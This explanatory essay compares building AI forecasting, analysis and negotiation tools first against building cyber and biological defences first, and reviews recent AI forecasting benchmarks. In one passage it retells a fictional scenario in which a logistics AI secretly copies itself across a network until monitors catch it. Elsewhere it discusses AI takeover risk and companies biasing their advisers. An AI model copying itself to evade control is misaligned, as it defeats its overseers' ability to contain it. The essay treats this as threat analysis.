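# Which defensive AI tools should be built first: forecasting and coordination tools, or cyber and biological defences?

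## What would be built first, and why would anyone have to choose?

Defensive AI tools are AI systems built to lower the risk of catastrophes, including those AI itself might cause. They can be as different as a system that estimates the probability of a war next year and one that searches a hospital's computers for security holes before criminals find them. A small community of researchers, funders and think tanks now asks which of these tools should be built first. Most of them worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a disaster from which civilisation never recovers.

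One position is to build forecasting, analysis and negotiation tools first, because they would improve every later decision. The other is to build defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks first, because those dangers may arrive soonest. Most people who write on the subject want some of each, and hardly anyone defends either order strictly, so both positions are partly reconstructed from what various writers say about timing.

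### Three kinds of tool

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, sorts the most promising applications into three clusters. Its publisher, Forethought, is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very rapid AI progress.

Epistemic tools help people find out what is true or likely. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes one called ambient superforecasting. A user types in a question about the future, as they would with a search engine, and gets back a probability as good as one from a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of prediction. Fact-checking and policy-analysis systems are also epistemic tools.

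Coordination tools help parties reach agreements and keep them. In a podcast interview about the paper, Vaintrob described how automated negotiation might work. Each party tells its AI delegate what it wants and what the delegate may disclose. The delegates go through a huge number of proposals, rejecting and amending them, and then each brings the result to its human principal to approve or reject. Human negotiators manage only a few such rounds because each new proposal takes so much time, and they often limit the number of parties for the same reason. Coordination tools also include those for treaty verification, such as an AI inspector that both sides trust not to leak what it sees.

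Threat-specific defences each protect against one named danger. For example, companies that make DNA to order can use software to check each order for the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe a wider cluster called risk-targeted applications. It includes automated research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In the interview, Vaintrob somewhat apologetically called it a "cop-out cluster", since it includes whatever specialists on a given risk would find useful. The dispute about what to build first is mostly about the cluster's cyber and biological parts.

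Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt justify choosing these three by arguing that people have to identify the challenges they face and the strategies that might work, then coordinate on those strategies, then carry them out. The order is logical, because governments cannot agree on a plan that nobody has thought of, and an agreement protects people only if someone carries it out.

The chain describes what any single challenge needs, and different challenges have reached different points along it. The paper does not set a timetable in which forecasting tools come first, then negotiation tools, then defences. For engineered pandemics, much of the identifying happened a generation ago. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, already recommended more disease monitoring, stockpiles of antidotes and rehearsals of emergency quarantine, and a lack of forecasts is not obviously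 what holds those measures up. A danger that nobody has yet described still has to be identified, so there a lack of forecasts does hold up the response. One reason Vaintrob gave for including the risk-targeted cluster was that people are already working on specific problems, so builders know who their users will be. She still considered it an open question which applications are most important to get early, and hoped that experts in each domain would take it up.

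### Why a few months might matter

Both sides assume that people can influence the order in which technologies appear. Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technology development, a term Nielsen (2024) traces to Bostrom's 2002 paper. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) takes its model from climate policy, where advancing low-emission technology limits the damage from older technology. Its version of the approach includes delaying a dangerous technology as well as advancing others that defend against it, make it safer or replace it. For this to work, someone has to foresee what a technology will do, and someone has to be able to change when it arrives. The paper finds that both are "sometimes viable". Because the approach depends on foresight, forecasting has a part to play even in a programme made up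 entirely of defences.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt adopt only part of this idea. They want to accelerate helpful applications and mostly leave slowing harmful ones to others. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains why. Slowing a technology usually takes broad agreement, because when one investor or developer holds back, another can step in. A team that wants a better treaty-verification tool can start building it without that agreement, and few people will object.

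Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it may be possible to bring an important application forward by a few weeks or months where the commercial value is obvious, and by many months or even years where the market has little interest. They do not expect anyone to speed one up by decades, but their central claim is that small gains can reverse the order in which a danger and its remedy appear.

Suppose, for illustration, that criminals get an AI system able to break into power-grid software in month 20, and that grid operators get a tool able to find and repair the same weaknesses in month 23. The grid would be exposed for three months. If builders sped up the repair tool by five months, operators would have it in month 18, before the criminals had their system. This reversal depends on the speed-up being longer than the gap. If the repair tool had been three years behind, the same speed-up would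 still have left the grid exposed for 31 months. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that such reversals are possible but do not document one. They also suggest that each month will matter more than it used to, because a month's delay corresponds to a larger difference in capability when AI is improving quickly.

They list four ways to bring an application forward:

- Better data, including tests that grade performance. A developer of forecasting systems needs dated records, so as to test a model on events it has not already read about. A developer of negotiation tools needs some agreed measure of a good deal.
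- Scaffolding, the software that surrounds a finished model and gives it instructions, outside tools and intermediate checks. Vaintrob recalled a 2023 study by the research institute Epoch in which improvements of this general sort, fine-tuning included, were worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation. The next general model may wipe out the advantage, so it pays only if it falls in a period that matters.
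- Computing power, or compute. Once AI systems do most of the research and development (automated R&D), whoever allocates the chips largely decides which applications progress. Builders can try to win over company leaders and governments before that happens.
- Fewer barriers to adoption. This can mean a simpler interface, a trusted brand, stronger privacy protection, or an institution that has prepared itself to use the tool.

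All four apply as readily to a pathogen-monitoring system as to a forecasting system, so the list does not favour either side. The same is true of the main objection, which is that any head start will not last, because commercial developers might have built the tool anyway or automation might soon make it trivial to copy. Forethought replies that a short-lived advantage can still be worth having at a crucial moment, and recommends work that the market neglects or that automation will reach late, such as work that needs human input or experiments on living things. That advice also supports both sides, since many epistemic tools need human judgements for training and vaccines need slow biological experiments.

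### The case for each order

The argument for building forecasting and coordination tools first starts from the premise that most catastrophes would be mistakes. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), calls them "unforced errors" because very few powerful people want extinction or an AI takeover, but many may misjudge the risk. If he is right, a tool that improves judgement helps against many dangers at once, including some that nobody has named, and helps people choose among defences. Coordination tools extend the benefit to cases where everyone sees the danger but no one dares to act alone. The earlier a tool is built, the more decisions it can improve. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that the order in which capabilities arrive may matter a lot when everything moves fast, and recommends serious investment before such tools become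 trivially cheap. Neither paper says that cyber or biological defences should wait, so the strict order is inferred from their arguments.

The argument for building defences first is about timing. Defences protect people only once they are in place, and good advice about a pandemic does not produce a stockpile of masks. The nearest thing to a published statement of this view is the foreword by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, to *The Launch Sequence*, a 2025 collection of project proposals. IFP argues that whether the offensive or defensive form of a capability comes first could have a large effect on whether a new risk materialises at all. It thinks cybersecurity defenders can quickly deploy the same AI skills that attackers use. Parts of biology look worse, because physical protections such as germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and flexible vaccine platforms would spread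 slowly compared with the worst pandemics. IFP therefore wants to use what it calls an "adaptation buffer", a period of warning before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. However, it does not rank defences above epistemic tools, and its plan depends on closely measuring what AI systems can do, which is itself epistemic work. It also warns that starting some defences too early would waste money.

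### What the two kinds of work compete for

The order matters because forecasting tools and biological defences draw on some of the same resources, in particular skilled people, philanthropic money, compute and the attention of officials. If their resources were entirely separate, both could go ahead at full speed.

Only some skills transfer between these projects. An engineer who builds test data and interfaces could do so for a forecasting system or for a scanner that finds software flaws, but a virologist or a ventilation engineer has much less to offer a forecasting project. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that perhaps 30% of the people in the existential-risk field should work on AI applications now, and that the share could later pass half. Vaintrob described these figures as loose, and they cover all three clusters together, with no breakdown of how to divide people among them.

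Philanthropic money is the easiest to redirect, but there is not much of it. IFP estimated that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment received roughly $100 million a year in 2025. Security companies spend far more, but their customers would not put that money into forecasting tools if they stopped spending it on cybersecurity. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Vaintrob, objected that the cybersecurity industry is so large that people motivated by existential risk can add little to it. Vaintrob was unsure, though she doubted that AI applications for cybersecurity were especially hard to speed up. She had said earlier that governments and biotechnology companies invest too little in security. If Moorhouse and Vaintrob are both right, a funder would compare a forecasting project with cybersecurity work that industry neglects.

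Compute probably matters less now than it will later. Forethought thinks that many useful epistemic tools could run on existing models and that the main shortage has shifted towards development effort, but that compute, trust and adoption will probably become tighter constraints as AI does more of the R&D. The same chips could then run either AI vaccine researchers or AI designers of negotiation software, so compute would move between the two kinds of work more easily than people ever did. It could not replace clinical trials or factories, which is one reason the two kinds of work would only partly compete even then.

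That leaves officials, and money can't buy more of their attention. A forecasting tool needs officials to read its forecasts and trust them enough to act. A biological defence needs them to write screening rules and fill stockpiles, and a cyber defence often has to pass through government procurement, which IFP names as a predictable bottleneck. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say that one attraction of building applications is that many people can do it in parallel, without competing for a few political levers. That seems right about building the applications but less convincing about getting them adopted, because the same few officials may have to handle both the tools and the defences.

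Some proposals include both kinds of tool. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025), written under forum names for the Existential Risk Observatory, combines defences in particular domains, AI safety and policy, and decision support, which includes forecasting and deal-making systems. In its fictional example, a logistics AI secretly copies itself across a network. Security monitors notice strange traffic, a decision-support system connects the separate alarms, and human operators cut the servers off in time. A fictional example can only show how the parts might fit together, but this one does show why each might be worth little alone, since the decision-support system would have had no alarms to connect without the monitors.

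Otto and SammyDMartin are less enthusiastic about more people going into either kind of work. They argue that cybersecurity and biosecurity are established fields that will use AI wherever it helps, and that leaders will adopt decision tools once the benefit is clear. They also think AI safety researchers are badly placed to get access to those leaders, and they doubt that existential-risk researchers should work on decision support at all. These objections are about who should do the work and don't settle how much society needs it.

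## Why would better forecasting and analysis improve later decisions?

How much society needs epistemic tools depends partly on how many catastrophes would come from bad judgement. Finnveden attributes most of the risk of AI takeover and extinction to avoidable mistakes. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power from the people who are supposed to control them. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, he writes that his own probability of a takeover would more than halve if people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. People are well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.

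This figure is Finnveden's personal estimate. He gives no starting probability or calculation, so nobody can check it. It also assumes that people in general judge the risk well, so a tool that improved the judgement of a few officials would achieve only part of the reduction.

Finnveden's argument from unforced errors needs an extra premise when applied to extinction, because a few people might want to cause it. The premise is that everyone else could stop them, which he strongly suspects is true. This matters for what to build first, because stopping a group that is making a pathogen takes more than knowing about the group. Accurate beliefs would help only if governments already had defences or still had time to build them. For deliberate attacks, then, the argument for epistemic tools is partly that they would lead governments to build those defences.

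### What good advice might change

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Leaders would then face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, including decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. A good forecasting system might help with all of these decisions, whereas a vaccine platform would be no use for most of them.

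Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, used COVID-19 as a worked case in a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He went through the pandemic stage by stage and asked what trusted AI advisers would have changed:

- Before the outbreak, they could have multiplied the yearly chance of a pandemic by the likely damage. Shulman puts the actual damage at more than $10 trillion, and thinks the calculation would have justified spending up to about $100 billion a year on prevention.
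- In Wuhan, senior officials could have had AI systems read the mixed reports from below and estimate the chance that the outbreak would get out of control. Local officials who were tempted to play it down could have followed the AI's advice and pointed to it if anyone blamed them.
- In the United States, advisers could have warned the president that the Centers for Disease Control was holding up testing, and shown him which steps were slowing the vaccine trials.

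Shulman has the benefit of hindsight, and the advisers he describes are much better than any that existed when he spoke. His account also shows that pandemic researchers already knew an outbreak could do damage on this scale, and they often named coronaviruses as the next big danger. Officials mainly lacked a forecast that they trusted and could safely act on. Most of the benefit in Shulman's story therefore comes from credibility and political cover, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't automatically have provided either.

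### Why Finnveden wants to start early

In *Project ideas*, another 2024 essay, Finnveden argues that waiting for more capable AI to tell us what to do might not work, because AI systems able to analyse a danger may arrive after the systems that cause it. He is unsure which will come first, but he worries because current AI methods work best where feedback is plentiful, and builders of a new technology usually get more of it than policy analysts do. A programmer can see within seconds whether a program runs or crashes, but nobody can replay a treaty negotiation with a different policy to see which was better. In the Forethought essay he adds that technical problems tend to be easier to state in precise mathematical terms, more self-contained and less political.

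AI companies might make the delay worse by using their systems almost exclusively for technical R&D. Finnveden doesn't think this delay would be permanent, because sufficiently capable AI should be easy to apply to forecasting. But it could still lead to mistakes around the time the most consequential systems first appear.

His remaining reasons concern path dependence, where early choices limit later ones. He thinks people often choose to learn the truth when someone presents the choice clearly enough. But people with poor ways of finding things out may be unable to tell which new method is better, so they stay with the old ones. A ministry that has scored its past forecasts could use the record to judge a new forecasting system, instead of having to rely on the vendor's claims. *AI for epistemics*, a later essay from Forethought, argues that feedback loops like this could push society towards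 much better or much worse reasoning than it has had before.

People may also accept a method more readily before they know its results. Suppose two political parties disagree about whether a carbon tax would destroy jobs. Before the analysis is run, each expects to be proved right, so they might agree to give weight to a particular AI system's conclusion. Once that conclusion favors one party, the other has a reason to call the system biased. Finnveden calls this a veil of ignorance. It is a reason to start using such systems before anyone knows what their conclusions will be on the most divisive questions. However, he notes that people who already distrust a similar method may expect unwelcome answers from the new one and oppose it from the start.

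An organisation that wants people to trust its forecasts in a crisis needs to build a track record beforehand. Finnveden takes as a model the Congressional Budget Office, which the United States set up in the 1970s so that Congress would rely less on figures from the executive branch. He cites a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed that the office had issued credible forecasts about both parties' proposals, and none disagreed. This is decent evidence that a non-partisan forecaster can keep its credibility for decades, but weaker evidence that its forecasts change how legislators vote.

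Finnveden considers the arguments for path dependence less solid than the arguments that good judgement matters. He can equally imagine AI companies investing steadily in forecasting or neglecting it, but he says this may only reflect his own ignorance. He also doesn't compare epistemic tools with defences. A reader of the Forethought essay on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why this work would be more important than testing AI systems for deception or cyber capabilities, a question the essay's arguments did not address.

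### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can test the claim that good forecasts improve every later decision. It uses the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before making a choice. Suppose a company has to decide whether to release or delay each AI system it builds, and 30% of the systems are dangerous. Releasing a dangerous system causes a loss of 100, delaying any system causes a loss of 20, and releasing a safe one causes no loss.

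Without a forecast, releasing every system would cause an average loss of 30 per system and delaying every system would cause a loss of 20, so the company should delay. Suppose it gets a forecasting tool that correctly flags 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. Out of 100 systems, the tool flags 24 of the 30 dangerous ones and 14 of the 70 safe ones. The company delays those 38 systems, for a loss of 760. It releases the other 62, six of which are dangerous and cause a loss of 600. The total loss is 1,360, so the expected loss per system falls by 6.4, from 20 to 13.6.

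If the company follows the advice only one time in four and otherwise delays as before, the gain falls to 1.6. Even a perfect forecast would not fully make up for this. It would be worth 14 to a company that always followed it, but only 3.5 to one that followed it one time in four, which is less than the imperfect forecast is worth to a company that always follows it. This is one reason to take seriously Forethought's expectation that getting people to trust the right tools will eventually be harder than building them.

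The forecast can also be useless to a company that would follow it perfectly. If 60% of systems are dangerous, a system the tool has not flagged still has a 27% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it would cost 27 on average, more than delaying it would, so the company should delay every system regardless of the forecast. With these costs and this accuracy, the forecast is useful only when the share of dangerous systems is between about 6% and 50%.

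The original gain of 6.4 involves six disasters for every 100 systems, whereas a company that delayed everything would have none. The company with the forecast still comes out ahead because it releases 56 safe systems on time. That might be a reasonable trade for ordinary accidents, but it looks much worse if the disaster is human extinction. Even an unflagged system has nearly a 10% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous release caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the company should therefore go back to delaying everything, and the forecast would again be worth nothing.

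So far the company has known how common dangerous systems are, but Finnveden is mostly worried about people who don't. Suppose 30% of systems are dangerous but the company believes 10% are. It releases everything and loses 30 per system on average. With the tool, a flag raises the company's estimate to about 31%, which is enough to make it delay. Its average loss falls to 13.6, a gain of 16.4, and disasters fall from 30 to six per 100 systems. The company could have got 10 of that gain without the tool, by learning the true figure and delaying everything.

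More serious misjudgements are harder to correct. A company that believed only 5% of its systems were dangerous would put the chance that a flagged system is dangerous at about 17%. Delay is worthwhile only if that chance is above 20%, so the company would release the system anyway.

| Situation | Loss without forecast | Loss with forecast | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of systems are dangerous and the company knows it | 20 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
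| The same, but the company follows the advice one time in four | 20 | 18.4 | 1.6 |
| 60% are dangerous and the company knows it | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30% are dangerous but the company believes 10% are | 30 | 13.6 | 16.4 |
| 30% are dangerous but the company believes 5% are | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Forecasts therefore improve only decisions in which the result could change what somebody does, and they help most when a decision-maker is moderately overconfident. Epistemic tools still have the advantage that they can be used for many decisions. If leaders used a tool for 20 decisions like this one and gained only 1.6 each time, the total would be 32. But this total assumes the tool would be equally accurate every time. Finnveden expects that for forecasts more than a year ahead, developers won't have known outcomes to train on and will have to rely on human feedback.

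Analysis can help even where a forecast cannot, because it may reveal an option that nobody had considered. If an analyst found a way to release systems in stages, with a loss of 8 each and no risk of disaster, the expected loss would fall from 20 to 8 whether 30% or 60% of the systems were dangerous. Finnveden hopes for something like this when he suggests that AI could help design treaties and monitoring systems. An argument based only on the accuracy of forecasts therefore probably understates the value of epistemic tools.

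### Would well-informed advisers recommend a halt?

The most ambitious version of the argument is that AI advisers might help prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems and progress becomes very fast. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber sets out the conditions for this. People would have to trust the advisers, and the advisers would have to deserve that trust by using reliable methods. Different advisers and people would also need enough common ground to trust each other's reasoning. Goldhaber thinks such advisers would recommend avoiding an intelligence explosion if and only if it was dangerous, and that humanity could coordinate around their advice.

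He imagines this happening in two ways. Members of the public might each hear from an adviser that they stand to lose, realise that nearly everyone else is hearing the same thing, and form a large majority against the race. Or governments might use advisers to understand their strategic situation and find agreements that leave all of them better off. He insists that nobody should build the advisers to argue for a halt. If a developer fixes the answer beforehand, people have no reason to trust it.

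Much of this argument depends on the words "if and only if", which require the advisers to be right about a question on which experts disagree and nobody has past cases to learn from. Goldhaber lists several ways the plan could fail. For example, AI companies would have a strong incentive to make their systems play down catastrophic risks, and building trustworthy advisers might take much longer than building more capable AI.

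Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI alignment, suggests in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) that AI systems with good enough strategic judgement might realise they are not ready to build their successors safely, and might help people bring about a pause. The proposal is for people who are fairly confident that AI systems near human level will share their developers' goals but who worry about what comes afterwards. Dai warns that if those systems do not share the goals, better strategic judgement could make it easier for them to take over.

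Finnveden sees a similar difficulty with AI advice about AI risk, since the risk is a reason to distrust the advice. He thinks the advice could still be useful if, for example, developers have aligned current systems but worry about more capable ones, or if people can check particular answers themselves.

Even correct advice might not produce a halt. One commenter on Dai's post pointed out that plenty of people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the ability to coordinate the world. This also seems to me the weakest part of Goldhaber's argument.

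 Two governments can receive the same warning and both keep going, because neither can tell whether the other has stopped.

### When the problem is incentives

The main objection is that people make many bad decisions despite understanding the danger. They may carry on because stopping would mean losing money, power or their place in a race. *Stop AI Now* notes that heads of AI companies talk about the risks and say they would like to slow down if they could, but it says they probably won't be able to pause at the critical moment.

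Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept moving towards a danger it had described in public. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems able to develop their own successors could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The company also said it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which was speeding up its work. Fortune (2026) reported that it was urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to sell shares to the public. Scientific American quoted a milder statement, that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing.

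Suppose such a company, in the worked example, bears the full 20 when it delays a system but only 10 of the 100 when it releases a dangerous one, because the rest of the harm falls on other people. It would release even a system it knew to be dangerous, so no forecast could change its choice. If it bore 40 of the 100, it would still release everything without a forecast, but it would delay the systems that the tool flagged. The tool starts to change the company's decisions once the company bears about 32 of the 100. A liability law or a regulator could therefore make the same forecast much more valuable.

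Finnveden accepts part of the objection. He says another significant reason he worries about AI takeover is that there could be races whose participants see the gap between winning and losing as comparable to the gap between losing and a takeover. But he argues that accurate beliefs would change the race too. He expects a government that saw a significant probability of takeover to stop domestic companies from racing. He is less sure about races between countries, but is "decently optimistic" that they would find a way to stop if everyone involved put the probability at 20% or more.

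He also argues that ignorance and incentives are hard to separate. Some people prefer to believe whatever suits them, and unclear evidence lets them do so while still thinking of themselves as truth-seekers. Clearer evidence would make that somewhat harder. This seems plausible for an executive who has persuaded himself that his product is safe, but it applies less to one who knows the danger and expects a competitor to go ahead anyway.

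Anthropic's behaviour is compatible with Finnveden's reply, because his argument depends on all the important players seeing the risk, and one company's warning does not achieve that. But this makes his argument more demanding, since a tool that convinced one cautious developer might change very little until it also convinced the developer's competitors and their governments.

Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a political version of the objection. He suggested that an opposition party might ask its own AI advisers how to slow down a vaccine to hurt the president's chances of re-election. Shulman replied that this tactic works only when voters blame the wrong people, and that even 5% of voters could have an enormous effect if they used honest AI advice to decide whom to blame. He added that leaders in power usually want policies that work, and wouldn't have to convince everyone else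 before using the advice. But he conceded that people tend to choose news that flatters their views, so it is uncertain whether even 5% would listen.

A reader commenting in Forethought's newsletter described good public understanding as roughly the product of how hard people try to understand and how able they are to do so. Epistemic tools mostly improve people's ability. If an official doesn't want to know whether a system is dangerous, a better forecast will do little good until a court, a regulator or the voters give them a reason to look at it.

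## How good are AI forecasting and analysis tools, and do decision-makers use them?

Since Shulman described trusted AI advisers in 2024, AI forecasters have roughly caught up with skilled humans on questions that resolve within a few months. The decisions that worry Finnveden and MacAskill play out over years, and there is much less evidence about how well AI forecasts that far ahead.

### Catching up with superforecasters

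Researchers often compare forecasters using the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to a ceasefire that happens and a 30% chance to a strike that doesn't would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, which average 0.065. Someone who always said 50% would get 0.25.

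*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a continuing test of AI forecasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute now runs. The systems predict events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, they can't have seen the answers in training. Each round has 500 questions. Half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Software generates the other half, the dataset questions, from records of things like share prices and armed conflicts. The institute scores forecasters from 0 to 100. Always saying 50% earns 50 points, and the forecaster in the example would earn about 74.5.

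Earlier in 2026, superforecasters led the best AI model by 0.017 Brier points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated this gap with about a year of AI progress and projected that it would close in November. It seems to have closed sooner. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%. These results are consistent with equal skill, but noise in the test could also hide a real difference.

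Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update them. In its experience, superforecasters do best when they argue in teams and revise their estimates as news arrives. The human and AI forecasters also answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable as the human scores age, and it planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

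On the market questions, forecasters also see the current price on the platform that supplied the question, which helps them considerably. The pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether 527 entries improved on that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than repeating it would have. None did demonstrably better after Dominus allowed for the few that would look good by luck among so many. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, scoring 76.6 and 75.6 on the institute's scale, compared with about 70.9 for repeating the price.

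This matters because nobody runs a busy prediction market on whether a particular clause in an arms treaty would hold. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the market price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%. Those models had no access to news, so the best systems' scores would probably fall less. But a Financial Times test described by Good Judgment gives some reason for concern. An AI system predicting American interest-rate decisions only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices.

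The forecasting platform Metaculus has a more recent comparison with humans. In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same questions. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, which resolved between January and May. The professionals answered some of these questions. Metaculus uses a peer score, which compares forecasters on the same questions. In the table, a score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

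| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the most recent results (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), the professionals' lead was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935), but professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a ministry would need to know which bots to rely on.

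In September 2026 an AI system also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions covered about four months and included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Entrants scored highest by staying closest to the right answer for longest. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens such results to exhibition matches.

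### What extra money would buy

The Cup's winner, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This weakens the case for spending philanthropic money on making short-range forecasts more accurate, because a hobbyist can apparently reach the frontier and companies are already trying to outperform him.

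The head start from building specialised tools also seems short. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus, estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasting about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasters. These figures roughly fit Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's estimate of a head start of weeks or months for commercially attractive applications.

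In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden advises against building things that others have a strong incentive to build better. He prefers projects such as automatically generating and resolving large numbers of forecasting questions, which would become more useful as computing power grows. By his standard, philanthropists should probably leave questions about oil prices to traders and work on questions that few customers pay to have answered.

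### Questions that take years to resolve

For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's AI forecaster took about five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave sensible reasons, including the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and the cost of refitting buildings with air-cleaning equipment. But nobody can score the forecast until 2040, and even then a single result would be little evidence of whether the system's long-range probabilities are reliable.

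Evidence from ForecastBench doesn't fill this gap. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the questions resolved so far have the shortest horizons.

Developers face a similar problem when they train a system. Finnveden imagines AI systems writing questions about tomorrow's newspaper, forecasting the answers, and checking them the next day, which would give developers a huge amount of data. Developers would have less data for events one to 12 months away, but perhaps still enough to learn which kinds of reasoning work. For longer horizons, where they would have only human feedback, he suggests using the medium-range questions to learn which arguments lead to accurate forecasts, and then teaching systems to use those arguments.

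This assumes that a good argument about next spring resembles a good argument about the next decade. A forecaster can often do well over a few months by assuming that things will stay much as they are. That assumption could be a serious mistake over ten years, because small trends compound and unprecedented events have time to happen.

Finnveden also suggests training a model only on old documents and asking it to predict what happened next. If its knowledge stopped 30 years ago, researchers could score its 30-year forecasts today. However, websites sometimes edit old articles, which leaks later information into them. Asking an ordinary model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were asked to do this. The review also casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because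 they relied on questions that had already resolved.

Evidence on whether skilled human forecasters keep their advantage over longer horizons is mixed. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, though everyone did worse as the horizon lengthened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers longer horizons. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about long-term risks, including pandemics and AI. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did equally well overall, so the superforecasters' records on other questions gave them no clear advantage, although 38 questions is a small sample.

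Forecasts of AI progress have been particularly poor. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of that year. Forecasters usually do well by asking how often something has happened before and adjusting a little, but this may work badly in a field that changes so quickly. Some experts reply that AI capabilities rise together, so years of underestimates may amount to one large mistake instead of many separate ones. Even so, forecasts of AI progress are the ones that matter most to Finnveden's argument about AI takeover.

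Officials also need conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if they chose a particular policy. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten in 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems still trailed the top superforecasters.

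Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead an official about cause and effect. A system might correctly predict that a country is more likely to have a bad epidemic if its government doubles its stockpile of masks. But this could be because governments buy masks when they see warning signs, in which case the forecast shouldn't discourage them from buying masks. The institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. They can't do this with a real government, and it is not yet known how well skill in the game would carry over.

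### Whether anyone acts on the forecasts

AI can make people better forecasters, at least in experiments. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 participants in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, made people's predictions 24–28% more accurate. Current assistants may help more. But this figure measures accuracy, and as the earlier worked example showed, a good prediction is worth much less if people rarely act on it.

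Cost is much less of a barrier than it used to be. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one from FutureSearch takes about ten minutes and costs a few dollars. An official could get AI forecasts for a dozen versions of a policy in a morning. AI systems can also provide the reasoning behind a forecast, which helps officials defend decisions to sceptical ministers.

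Some organisations buy these forecasts. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen says hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy because they can move fast when they expect to make money. Another company, Mantic, supplies a large American firm with scenarios for how regulation in its industry might develop, and has worked for the British government. Its co-founder says some customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions.

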